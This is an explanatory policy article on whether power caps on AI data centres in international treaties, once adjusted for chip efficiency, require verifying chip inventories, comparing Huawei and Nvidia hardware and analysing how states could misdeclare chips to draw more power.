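# Whether efficiency-adjusted power caps on AI computing require verifying chip inventories

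## What a megawatt cap measures and why it appeals to treaty designers

Researchers have proposed several international agreements to slow or halt the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most would control computing hardware, since developing a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. A power cap would do this indirectly, by limiting the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that AI data centres may draw, either at one facility or across a whole country. Electricity is easier to observe than chips, but chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, so the cap must be adjusted for efficiency to limit computing equally. Can a treaty make that adjustment without checking which chips each facility runs?

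A megawatt cap treats two data centres that each draw 100 MW as equal, even if one can do much more computing than the other. A site running current chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, can do much more than one running Ascend chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, but the electricity meter reads the same at both.

### Power, energy and computing

Power is the rate at which a facility uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A site that draws 100 MW continuously for a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours.

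Computing can also be measured as a rate or as a total. Computing capacity is a rate, the maximum number of arithmetic operations per second that the installed chips can perform. Engineers state it in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) for a given number format, because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. The total is the number of operations a site performs, measured in FLOP, and depends on how long the chips run and how busy the operator keeps them.

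An AI chip is a processor built to do many of a neural network's calculations at once. Operators mount the chips in servers and the servers in tall metal cabinets called racks. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the racks, their power supply and their cooling. Analysts often compare different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

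Performance per watt connects the electrical side with the computing side:

computing capacity = power × performance per watt

A power cap limits only the first term on the right. An operator who replaces old chips with more efficient ones gains computing capacity without using more power.

### Why power is an attractive unit

A large data centre takes in its electricity at a few connection points, so a verifier (the body that checks compliance) needs only a few meters. If the site buys from the grid, the utility already records its consumption for billing. Reading a meter gives the verifier no access to chips, software or customers' data. That matters politically because states may find on-site inspections intrusive and object on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

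Their survey covers ten ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement and places energy monitoring among the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that one state can use without another's approval. A state could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. The argument is that an analyst can use the energy reaching a data centre to estimate how many FLOP the site completed, and so whether it exceeds its permitted size. In a loose precedent from economics, researchers have compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were too high.

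Wasil and colleagues concede that such estimates may be good enough only for large violations, and that the conversion from energy to FLOP needs more research. These limits matter for a power cap because the conversion depends on performance per watt. An analyst who does not know what hardware a site runs can be wrong by as much as performance per watt varies across the possible hardware.

Researchers disagree about how well power monitoring works without the other side's help. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where enforcement of AI agreements would fail, argues that monitoring requires the cooperation of utilities, which limits its use against an adversary. Espionage might fill part of the gap, though a treaty could hardly rely on it. The objection seems weaker for sites that a state has declared, because a treaty that capped power could require members to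 open utility records and accept meters. It still applies to undeclared sites. An operator can also generate electricity off the grid, leaving utilities with no record to share. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies that encourage data centres to generate their own power may make this common. Wasil and colleagues list a related trick, putting the data centre inside a power plant.

### What an outsider can find

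Large sites are also easier for a verifier to find because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is easy to see. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that without deliberate concealment, facilities of about 10 MW and above remain mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one kilowatt each. Below 10 MW, detection gets much harder.

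Their explanation is based on cooling. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI site fits on about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has a cooling tower. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, or about 100 H100-equivalents, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

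The direct evidence for the 10 MW line is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unclear where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

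Concealment has the opposite effect. They do not think outsiders can rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is trying to hide it, although hiding the larger one would be difficult. They cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for and sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

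Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell a verifier where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of facilities, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15% of the chips. A cap on a single site can work despite this gap, provided the cap is well above 10 MW. A cap on a whole country is harder to check, because the verifier has to add up every site, and an operator can spread a large cluster over many small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

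### A large load need not be AI

A facility that draws 10 MW is not necessarily an AI site, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that the size of a load cannot by itself identify one. Data centres draw power steadily, day and night, while most commercial buildings follow the working day. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Many data centres also do ordinary computing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which was probably an undercount, with Chinese sites among those missing.

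A power cap therefore needs a rule for which loads count. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, contains one. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain safeguards. Under the bill, a facility counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models at scale. A facility also counts, whatever its use, if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and its design includes either liquid cooling of the hardware or racks that can each receive 20 kW or more.

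A verifier could apply most of this second test from electrical and cooling plans, without counting chips, which makes it interesting for treaty purposes. But the test is imprecise. A cryptocurrency mine of more than 20 MW that submerges its machines in liquid would meet it, while a 15 MW AI site would not. The AI site would be covered only if someone could show what its owner used it for. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each site's energy use, water use, noise and much else, and would give the Secretary the power to inspect. The reports would not have to include the type or number of chips.

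The 20 MW figure determines which buildings fall under a national ban on construction. It does not cap the power that existing sites may draw. The bill binds no other country directly, although it would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), but the Associated Press report in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had already called the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber.

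### What the existing drafts limit

No published treaty draft appears to set its limit in megawatts. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed to ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, and later drafts have kept to units of that kind. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four of them concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main thresholds are these:

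| Proposal | Training: banned above | Training: licensed or monitored above | Processing speed: banned above | Processing speed: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
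| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Five of the eight proposals include power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, lists it among methods for locating chips, along with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Once the coalition of states has located the chips, it gathers them into monitored facilities, where inspectors at first have continuous physical access. Under a megawatt cap, the treaty would instead limit power itself.

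The drafters chose FLOP because they care about what AI systems can do. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the Scher draft, explains that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal. But nobody can measure a system's capabilities before training it, and by then it may be too late. Training computation correlates reasonably well with capability, and a treaty can set a limit on it in advance. Power is a less direct measure of capability, because calculating training computation from it requires knowing the chips' performance per watt, how much of their capacity they deliver in practice, and how long they run.

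The total computation a power-capped site can perform depends on how long it runs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format, so a 10 MW site with 10,000 of them has a capacity of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If a training run achieves 40% of that, it passes Scher and colleagues' ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre both propose in about eight years. A cap of 10 MW per site would therefore be nearly useless for enforcing the lower limit, but fairly tight for the higher one as long as nobody combined several sites.

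Limits on processing speed are more like a power cap, because they also restrict a rate. Miotti and colleagues' ban at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s corresponds to about 10 MW, roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and Aguirre's at 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100 MW. The 16 H100-equivalents in the Scher draft would draw about 16 kW, far too little to notice from outside. These conversions all assume H100s. On chips with twice the performance per watt, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need only 5 MW, too little for satellites to find reliably.

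Governments are still some way from negotiating limits on AI computing, whether in megawatts or any other unit. The US–China dialogue on AI is to cover the testing of advanced models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

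## How much computing a megawatt buys on Huawei and Nvidia hardware

To correct a power cap for efficiency, treaty drafters need the efficiency ratio k, which is the performance per watt of the more efficient hardware divided by that of the less efficient hardware. They could ignore k if it were close to 1, but it is about 2.3 for the large AI systems that Huawei and Nvidia were selling in 2025. Other reasonable comparisons of the two companies' hardware give values from below 2 to above 5, depending on the chips and the workload.

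### The ratio between two whole systems

Whole systems make a better comparison than single chips, because a meter at the site also records the power used by network equipment, ordinary processors and fans. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is one rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. An Ascend chip has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, and Huawei makes up for this by using five times as many.

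Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared the two systems for SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces the firm's figures. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, CloudMatrix performs 300 petaflops (PFLOPS, 10¹⁵ operations per second) and draws 559 kW. The Nvidia rack performs 180 PFLOPS and draws 145 kW. Performance per watt follows by division:

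- CloudMatrix 384: 300 PFLOPS ÷ 559 kW = 0.54 PFLOPS per kW
- GB200 NVL72: 180 PFLOPS ÷ 145 kW = 1.24 PFLOPS per kW
- k = 1.24 ÷ 0.54 = 2.3

One PFLOPS per kilowatt is the same as one teraflops (TFLOPS, 10¹² operations per second) per watt, the more convenient unit for single chips.

A 100 MW site that used all its power for such systems could run about 690 of the Nvidia racks, which would have a computing capacity of 124 exaflops (EFLOPS, 10¹⁸ operations per second). Alternatively, it could run 179 CloudMatrix systems, which would have a capacity of 54 EFLOPS. The Huawei site would hold about 69,000 AI chips, compared with 50,000 at the Nvidia site, but have less than half the computing capacity. It would need 231 MW to match the Nvidia site. Real sites also use power to cool the building, which lowers both capacities but doesn't change the ratio if both sites use the same share of their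 power for cooling.

Patel and colleagues give higher ratios, 2.6 in the subtitle of their analysis and 2.5 in the text. The computing figures are the same in both places and in Tom's Hardware, so the differences presumably come from the power estimates. In the text, CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack and performs 1.67 times as many operations, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. Tom's Hardware lists 559 kW for CloudMatrix and 145 kW for the Nvidia rack, or 3.9 times as much power, which gives 2.3. A ratio of 2.6 would require CloudMatrix to draw 4.3 times as much, so the subtitle probably reflects a third power estimate. A treaty that used 2.6 instead of 2.3 would allow a Huawei site 13% more power.

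*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the Nvidia figure. It describes a 150 MW data centre where Meta runs about 83,000 GB200 chips, and gives a calculated maximum power draw of 72.1 kW for a rack of 36 chips, or 144 kW for 72 chips. This is very close to 145 kW, although Meta's racks contain more ordinary processors and network cards than Nvidia's standard design.

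But Meta sets aside only 49.2 kW for each rack, because the parts of a rack almost never draw peak power at the same time. On that basis, 72 chips need 98 kW, a third less than the figure in the comparison. Dividing Nvidia's capacity by Meta's 98 kW and Huawei's by its full 559 kW would raise k from 2.3 to about 3.4 without any change in the hardware. A treaty would therefore have to define power the same way for every system, preferably as measured power.

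### The Ascend 950, the B300 and Rubin

The comparison so far covers hardware from 2024 and 2025. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. The 950PR is for processing users' prompts to a language model, and the 950DT is for generating the answers and for training. Epoch AI puts the 950 at 2 PFLOPS in FP4, a 4-bit number format, and Nvidia's B300 at 13.5 PFLOPS, which is 6.75 times as much per chip. The B300 uses more power, so the gap per watt is smaller.

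The size of the difference depends on how much power the chips draw. TrendForce reports 600 W for the Atlas 350, a plug-in card. It carries a version of the 950PR with fewer active cores, which Huawei rates at 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and 0.425 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 1,200 W and 2.5 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format for the B300. In FP4, the Huawei card delivers 2.6 TFLOPS per watt and the B300 delivers 11.3, so k is 4.3. In 16-bit formats, they deliver 0.71 and 2.08, so k is 2.9.

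These two ratios leave out the rest of the server. Huawei publishes figures for a complete server, the Atlas 650E, which holds eight 950DT chips and draws at most 14.5 kW. Its ratings work out to 0.23 TFLOPS per watt in 16-bit, 0.44 in 8-bit and 0.86 in FP4. The 16-bit figure is less than half of CloudMatrix's 0.54, even though the chip is newer. Comparing it with the figure for Nvidia's GB200 rack gives a k of 5.3.

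That is probably too high for normal operation. The 14.5 kW is a maximum, not a typical draw, and it includes two ordinary processors and 30 fan modules. Huawei's larger Atlas 950 system uses liquid cooling, and each of its 64-chip cabinets has a 100 kW power supply. If the chips are the fastest version of the 950DT, with 547 TFLOPS each, the cabinet achieves at least 0.35 TFLOPS per watt and k is at most 3.5. k could be well below 3.5, since the power supply's rating is the most the cabinet can draw.

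Even so, part of the decline looks real. According to Epoch AI, the 910C had two pieces of processor silicon of about 665 mm² each, and Huawei cut them to about 400 mm² for the 950. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on China's own chip factories. As a result, the fastest 950DT performs fewer 16-bit operations per second than the 910C, which reaches about 750 TFLOPS. Huawei focused instead on 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which are useful for running finished models. A treaty that assumed every generation is more efficient than the last could be wrong about the 950, at least in 16-bit formats.

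Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, widens the gap again, but the evidence so far comes from companies that gain from selling it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, claims ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) per megawatt in its own tests with the model DeepSeek R1. Neither figure can be converted into a ratio with Huawei without Rubin's system power and its rating in a stated number format. Multiplying 5.4 by one of the ratios above would mix two different measures.

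### Number format and memory bandwidth

Switching from 16-bit formats to FP4 makes Nvidia's B300 5.4 times faster but the 950DT in Huawei's server only 3.7 times faster, which raises k between the two companies' newest chips from 2.9 to 4.3. An efficiency factor based on 16-bit arithmetic would therefore understate Nvidia's advantage wherever operators run models in FP4.

A second complication is that a chip's speed is often limited by its memory rather than its arithmetic. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory, and if they arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. According to Epoch AI, arithmetic speed matters most when a language model processes a prompt, because the model performs many operations on each piece of data it fetches. When the model generates an answer, it has to read its stored parameters repeatedly for comparatively little arithmetic,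 so the speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of memory.

Huawei's disadvantage in memory is much smaller. Tom's Hardware gives three ratios for CloudMatrix and the GB200 rack:

| Measure | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per TFLOPS (BF16) | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth | 455 W | 252 W | 1.8 |
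| Power per TB of memory | 11.4 kW | 10.5 kW | 1.1 |

The difference is clearer with the Atlas 650E. Its eight chips each have 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so at 14.5 kW the server needs 453 W per TB/s, practically the same as CloudMatrix. Between this server and Nvidia's rack, k is still 1.8 when measured by bandwidth but 5.3 when measured by 16-bit arithmetic.

If a treaty allowed CloudMatrix sites 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia sites, to give both the same arithmetic capacity, the CloudMatrix sites would have 28% more memory bandwidth and might serve more users. If the treaty used the Atlas 650E's ratio of 5.3 instead, they would have almost three times the bandwidth of the Nvidia sites. An arithmetic factor seems right for a treaty that is mainly about training, as most published drafts are, because training depends more heavily on arithmetic. However, it is a poor measure of how many copies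 of a finished model a site can run.

### Software and measured output

All these figures are peak ratings. Actual performance also depends on software. SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, InferenceX, tests chips on current language models. To compare sites, it divides the tokens a system processes per second by the utility power set aside for that system, including power delivery and cooling, as defined in SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*. The power figure comes from a capacity model rather than a meter.

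*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks one model on several chips for six weeks after its release. At 50 tokens per second per user, Nvidia's B200 began at about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt and reached nearly 500,000 by 5 June. The hardware and the power allowance of 2.17 kW per chip stayed the same, so better software alone raised output by a factor of about 1.7. AMD's MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in 26 days, though its software barely worked at the start.

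PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports a larger gain for Nvidia's GB300. Output per chip rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second between April and June 2026. Only the later run used multi-token prediction, where the model drafts several tokens ahead, so the fivefold increase comes from both better engineering and a different method.

No comparable measurement settles the question for Huawei. Shan and colleagues profiled the 950DT running a smaller version of the same model and showed how the chip overlaps calculation with communication, but they left the direct comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 for a later article. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates from modelling that one Nvidia B300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when serving users. If each Ascend chip drew 600 W, as the Atlas 350 does, the B300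 would do about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much work per watt. This range is rough because the Ascend chips in the estimate may not be the type used in the Atlas 350, and the underlying benchmark favoured Nvidia with faster settings, shorter prompts and better-tuned software.

The evidence on the older 910C is also hard to interpret. Blablová and Rahman cite a test by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. They take this to mean 60% of the H100's theoretical maximum, which would put the 910C at about 80% of its own maximum. But the H100 reaches only 70 to 75% of its maximum in benchmarks. If DeepSeek compared the chips' measured performance, the 910C reached at most 60% of its own maximum. Blablová and Rahman list 700 W for both chips, so k between the H100 and the 910C would be about 1.7 on this test, compared with 1.3 from the ratings.

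Huawei's software can also improve quickly. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Shan and colleagues confirm that when DeepSeek V4 came out in 2026, Huawei had working software for running it on the day of release. A treaty based on real output would have to revise its efficiency factors every few weeks. Peak ratings avoid this problem but miss much of the difference between what two sites can do.

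### The operating point

An operator can also change a chip's performance per watt by choosing its clock speed and voltage. Power rises faster than clock speed, so the last few per cent of performance take disproportionately more power. Performance per watt also drops at very low settings, because a chip uses some power just by being switched on, so the best setting is somewhere between.

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), a study from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany, looked for that setting on three chips: Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI300X. The researchers limited each chip's power in steps of 100 W, from 200 W up to 700 W, and also ran the MI300X at its maximum of 750 W. At every step they measured throughput on five tasks. Three were training runs for image models, and the other two were training and running Llama 3 8B, a small language model.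 Every test used four chips in one server. The language-model training gave these results:

| Chip | Tokens per second per chip at 400 W | Tokens per second per chip at full power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 24,853 | 30,271 (700 W) |
| H200 | 22,286 | 34,107 (700 W) |
| MI300X | 13,120 | 16,843 (750 W) |

Cutting the H100's limit from 700 W to 400 W reduced its power by 43% but its throughput by only 18%. If the chip draws its full limit in both cases, it processes about 1.4 times as many tokens per watt at the lower setting. The best limit varied by task and chip. For the H100, it was 300 W on three tasks and 400 W on the other two. For the H200, it was 400 W on most tasks and 500 W for language-model training.

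The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic rating and differ mainly in their memory. Yet the H100 was 12% faster at 400 W and the H200 was 13% faster at 700 W, so which one is more efficient depends on the power setting.

AMD's results show that ratings can mislead. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the MI300X should perform 1.74 TFLOPS per watt in a 16-bit format, more than the H100's 1.41. But in the Erlangen tests, the H100 processed 1.9 times as many tokens as the MI300X with both at 400 W. The researchers attribute much of this gap to AMD's less mature software, which often took 15 minutes to start training. They tested only small models on a single server, and limits below 400 W had no effect on the MI300X, so the exact ratio may not hold at large sites. Still, a treaty that set its factors from ratings would have wrongly ranked the MI300X above the H100 for this task.

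At the scale of a whole site, Meta's engineers turned the choice of setting into an optimisation problem. In the notation of Ardestani and colleagues, a site with total power P and a limit of p watts on each chip has the throughput

T(p) = P × f(p) ÷ g(p)

where f(p) is the performance of one chip at that limit and g(p) is all the power the site spends per chip, including the chip's share of processors and network equipment. A lower limit slows each chip down but leaves power for more of them. The engineers' simulations projected that going from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would cost each GB200 5% of its performance and raise the throughput of the whole site by 9%, provided Meta bought more chips to use the spare power. At 900 W each chip would lose 12%, and the site would gain only 6%.

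On chip power alone, a 900 W limit would look slightly better than a 1,000 W limit. The site as a whole does worse at 900 W because each additional chip needs supporting equipment, which uses the same power however slowly the chip runs. Meta planned for a 960 W limit and raised it to 1,020 W after measurements showed that the racks were drawing less power than expected.

A power cap would put every operator in Meta's position, with a fixed number of megawatts and a reason to run more chips at lower power. According to Meta's planning figures, 150 MW can support 86,000 chips at 960 W each or 74,000 at 1,200 W each, and the larger group does about 11% more work. A verifier could not determine which setting the operator used from a meter reading, which would be 150 MW in both cases, or from a list of chip models.

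### Differences within one maker's range

A verifier needs to know more than which company supplied a site's chips, because efficiency differs too much between generations. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt. More exactly, they projected that a 150 MW site would do 1.9 times as much training work with GB200s limited to 960 W as with H100s, and 1.7 times as much with GB200s at full power. A verifier who knows that a site runs Nvidia hardware, but not which generation, could misjudge its computing power by almost as much as one who mistakes Huawei's CloudMatrix for a GB200 system.

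The two companies' ranges also overlap. The table divides each chip's 16-bit rating by its power, mostly from Blablová and Rahman's data, with the Atlas 350 added:

| Chip | Maker | Rating (TFLOPS) | Power (W) | TFLOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | Nvidia | 125 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Atlas 350, with 950PR (2026) | Huawei | 425 | 600 | 0.71 |
| A100 (2020) | Nvidia | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
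| Ascend 910A (2019) | Huawei | 256 | 310 | 0.83 |
| Ascend 910B (2022) | Huawei | 376 | 400 | 0.94 |
| Ascend 910C (2024) | Huawei | 752 | 700 | 1.07 |
| H100 (2022) | Nvidia | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |
| B300 (2025) | Nvidia | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| B200 (2024) | Nvidia | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |

Blablová and Rahman list a slightly higher 1.14 for the 910C, which does not match their own figures for its speed and power. With either value, Nvidia's A100 is less efficient than three Ascend chips. Within Nvidia's range, the most efficient chip performs 5.4 times as many operations per watt as the least efficient, a larger gap than any in the table between a Huawei chip and a later Nvidia one. The H100 is only 1.3 times as efficient as the 910C.

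A site's location doesn't identify the maker of its chips either. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that China's leading AI developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Many developers used Ascend chips to run finished models and kept their limited Nvidia supplies for training. A 100 MW site in China could therefore hold A100s, H100s, Ascend chips or a mixture, and its computing capacity could vary by a factor of two or more.

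## The argument that correcting for efficiency requires a chip inventory

The right efficiency factor for a site depends on its chips. If a verifier has to go inside to identify them, correcting for efficiency removes the main attraction of a power cap. The argument has six premises:

1. When chips differ in performance per watt, equal megawatts allow unequal computing.
2. An acceptable cap must correct for this inequality.
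3. The correct factor for a facility is the average performance per watt of the chips it runs, weighted by the power that each type uses.
4. A verifier can know that average only by learning which chips are there.
5. Learning which chips are there is inventory verification, and takes the same access and effort.
6. Once the verifier knows the inventory, power readings add nothing.

Therefore an efficiency-adjusted power cap is really an inventory check, and has no advantage over limiting chips directly.

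This argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it resemble a published one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that verifiers concentrate on tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because checks on data centres end up being checks on chips anyway, so monitoring the chips may be simpler. Another reason is that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw only about 5 MW if they were H100s. Methods for training one model across several distant sites may eventually let many such clusters work together. But the paper discusses rules for data centres in general, not efficiency factors, and it still recommends monitoring both chips and buildings.

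Premise 1 is true of current hardware. The efficiency ratio k was about 2.3 between the large Huawei and Nvidia systems of 2025. The gap between old and new Nvidia chips can be wider, so the premise would hold even between two American sites.

### The average for a mixed site

Premise 3 needs some algebra. Suppose a site draws power P and runs two types of chip. Let s be the share of its power that goes to the efficient type, with performance per watt e_high, and let e_low be the performance per watt of the other type. Adding the two groups together gives

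capacity = P × (s × e_high + (1 − s) × e_low)

Since k is e_high divided by e_low, the same formula can be written as

capacity = P × e_low × (1 + s(k − 1))

If the verifier believes that all the chips are inefficient, it credits the site with a capacity of P × e_low. The true capacity is higher by the fraction s(k − 1). If efficient chips use 20% of the power, the excess is 0.2 × 1.3 = 26% at k = 2.3, and 0.2 × 4 = 80% at k = 5. For example, a verifier that believed a 100 MW site held only CloudMatrix systems would credit it with 54 EFLOPS. If GB200 racks used a fifth of the power, the site would have about 68 EFLOPS.

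The formula also shows how precisely the verifier needs to know s. If the treaty tolerates a 10% excess, a site that claims to have no efficient chips can secretly run them on up to 7.7% of its power at k = 2.3, but only 2.5% at k = 5. At k = 2.3, a 100 MW site could hide about 3,800 Blackwell chips this way. The verifier can therefore miss a few racks of efficient chips without the excess passing 10%, but not a whole hall.

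A site may also admit to having some efficient chips while understating their share. If it declares a share d and the true share is s, the excess is

(s − d)(k − 1) ÷ (1 + d(k − 1))

At k = 2.3, a site that declares that efficient chips use 50% of its power, when they actually use 70%, produces an excess of 16%. A site that declares 0% when the truth is 20% produces an excess of 26%, although both sites misreport a fifth of their power. A lie of the same size therefore produces a larger excess at a site that claims to have only inefficient chips.

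Premise 3 follows from this arithmetic as long as the treaty limits computing capacity. The arithmetic extends to any number of chip types, with one more term for each. The weights must be shares of power, not shares of the chip count. For example, a site might have 10,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems. Including supporting equipment, each Blackwell chip needs about 2.0 kW and each Ascend chip about 1.5 kW. The Blackwell chips are half of the total but use 58% of the site's 35 MW. A verifier who counted chips and set s at 50% would underestimate the site's capacity by 6%.

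The treaty must also specify the number format and the operating point, because a chip's performance per watt depends on both. A list of chip types therefore provides slightly less information than premise 3 requires, unless the parties agree on one rating for each type and use it regardless of how operators run the chips.

The premise fails for treaties that limit the computing a site actually performs, as most of the published drafts do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier could estimate that total by multiplying the chips' power draw by the operations they perform per watt, moment by moment, and adding up the results. This formula resembles the one above, but operations per watt now vary with the type of calculation, how much data the chips move, their clock speed, cooling and wear.

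Baker and colleagues report that chips can achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical maximum, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computing an operator could hide. For a treaty of this kind, even a perfect inventory would not give the verifier enough information.

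### How the correction changes the incentives

A plain megawatt cap is the same whatever chips an operator uses, so the operator gains nothing by lying about them but can gain a lot of computing by replacing them with more efficient ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. A site that kept up with this rate would almost double its computing in two years and multiply it by more than five in five years, without using any more power.

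An efficiency-adjusted cap limits the product of power and the efficiency factor, so an operator with a lower factor may draw more power. Suppose the limit is 54 EFLOPS. A CloudMatrix site reaches it at 100 MW, and a site with GB200 racks reaches it at about 43 MW. If the GB200 operator convinced the verifier that its racks were CloudMatrix systems, it could draw 100 MW and have 124 EFLOPS. A party that understates its efficiency by a factor of k can draw k times the power it is entitled to and get k times the computing.

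A power meter cannot detect this kind of cheating, because the site draws exactly the power the treaty allows for the chips it has declared. The verifier can catch the violation only by checking the declaration. The reward for lying also grows with k, so the incentive to cheat is strongest where the correction is most needed.

An operator who installs chips that are 40% more efficient and reports them must cut the power of a 100 MW site to 71 MW. The operator keeps the same computing capacity and pays less for electricity, so upgrading may still be worthwhile. But an operator who left the new chips unreported and kept drawing 100 MW would have 40% more computing capacity. Any delivery of new hardware can make a declaration that was true when the treaty began false, so the verifier has to keep checking.

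Baker and colleagues describe a similar trick with workloads. In the same time, one server can perform either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and another can perform either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator can hide half of the work by claiming that each server ran its slower workload when it actually ran its faster one. They propose rejecting combinations of claims that would waste the hardware, reasoning that an honest operator has no reason to run it so inefficiently.

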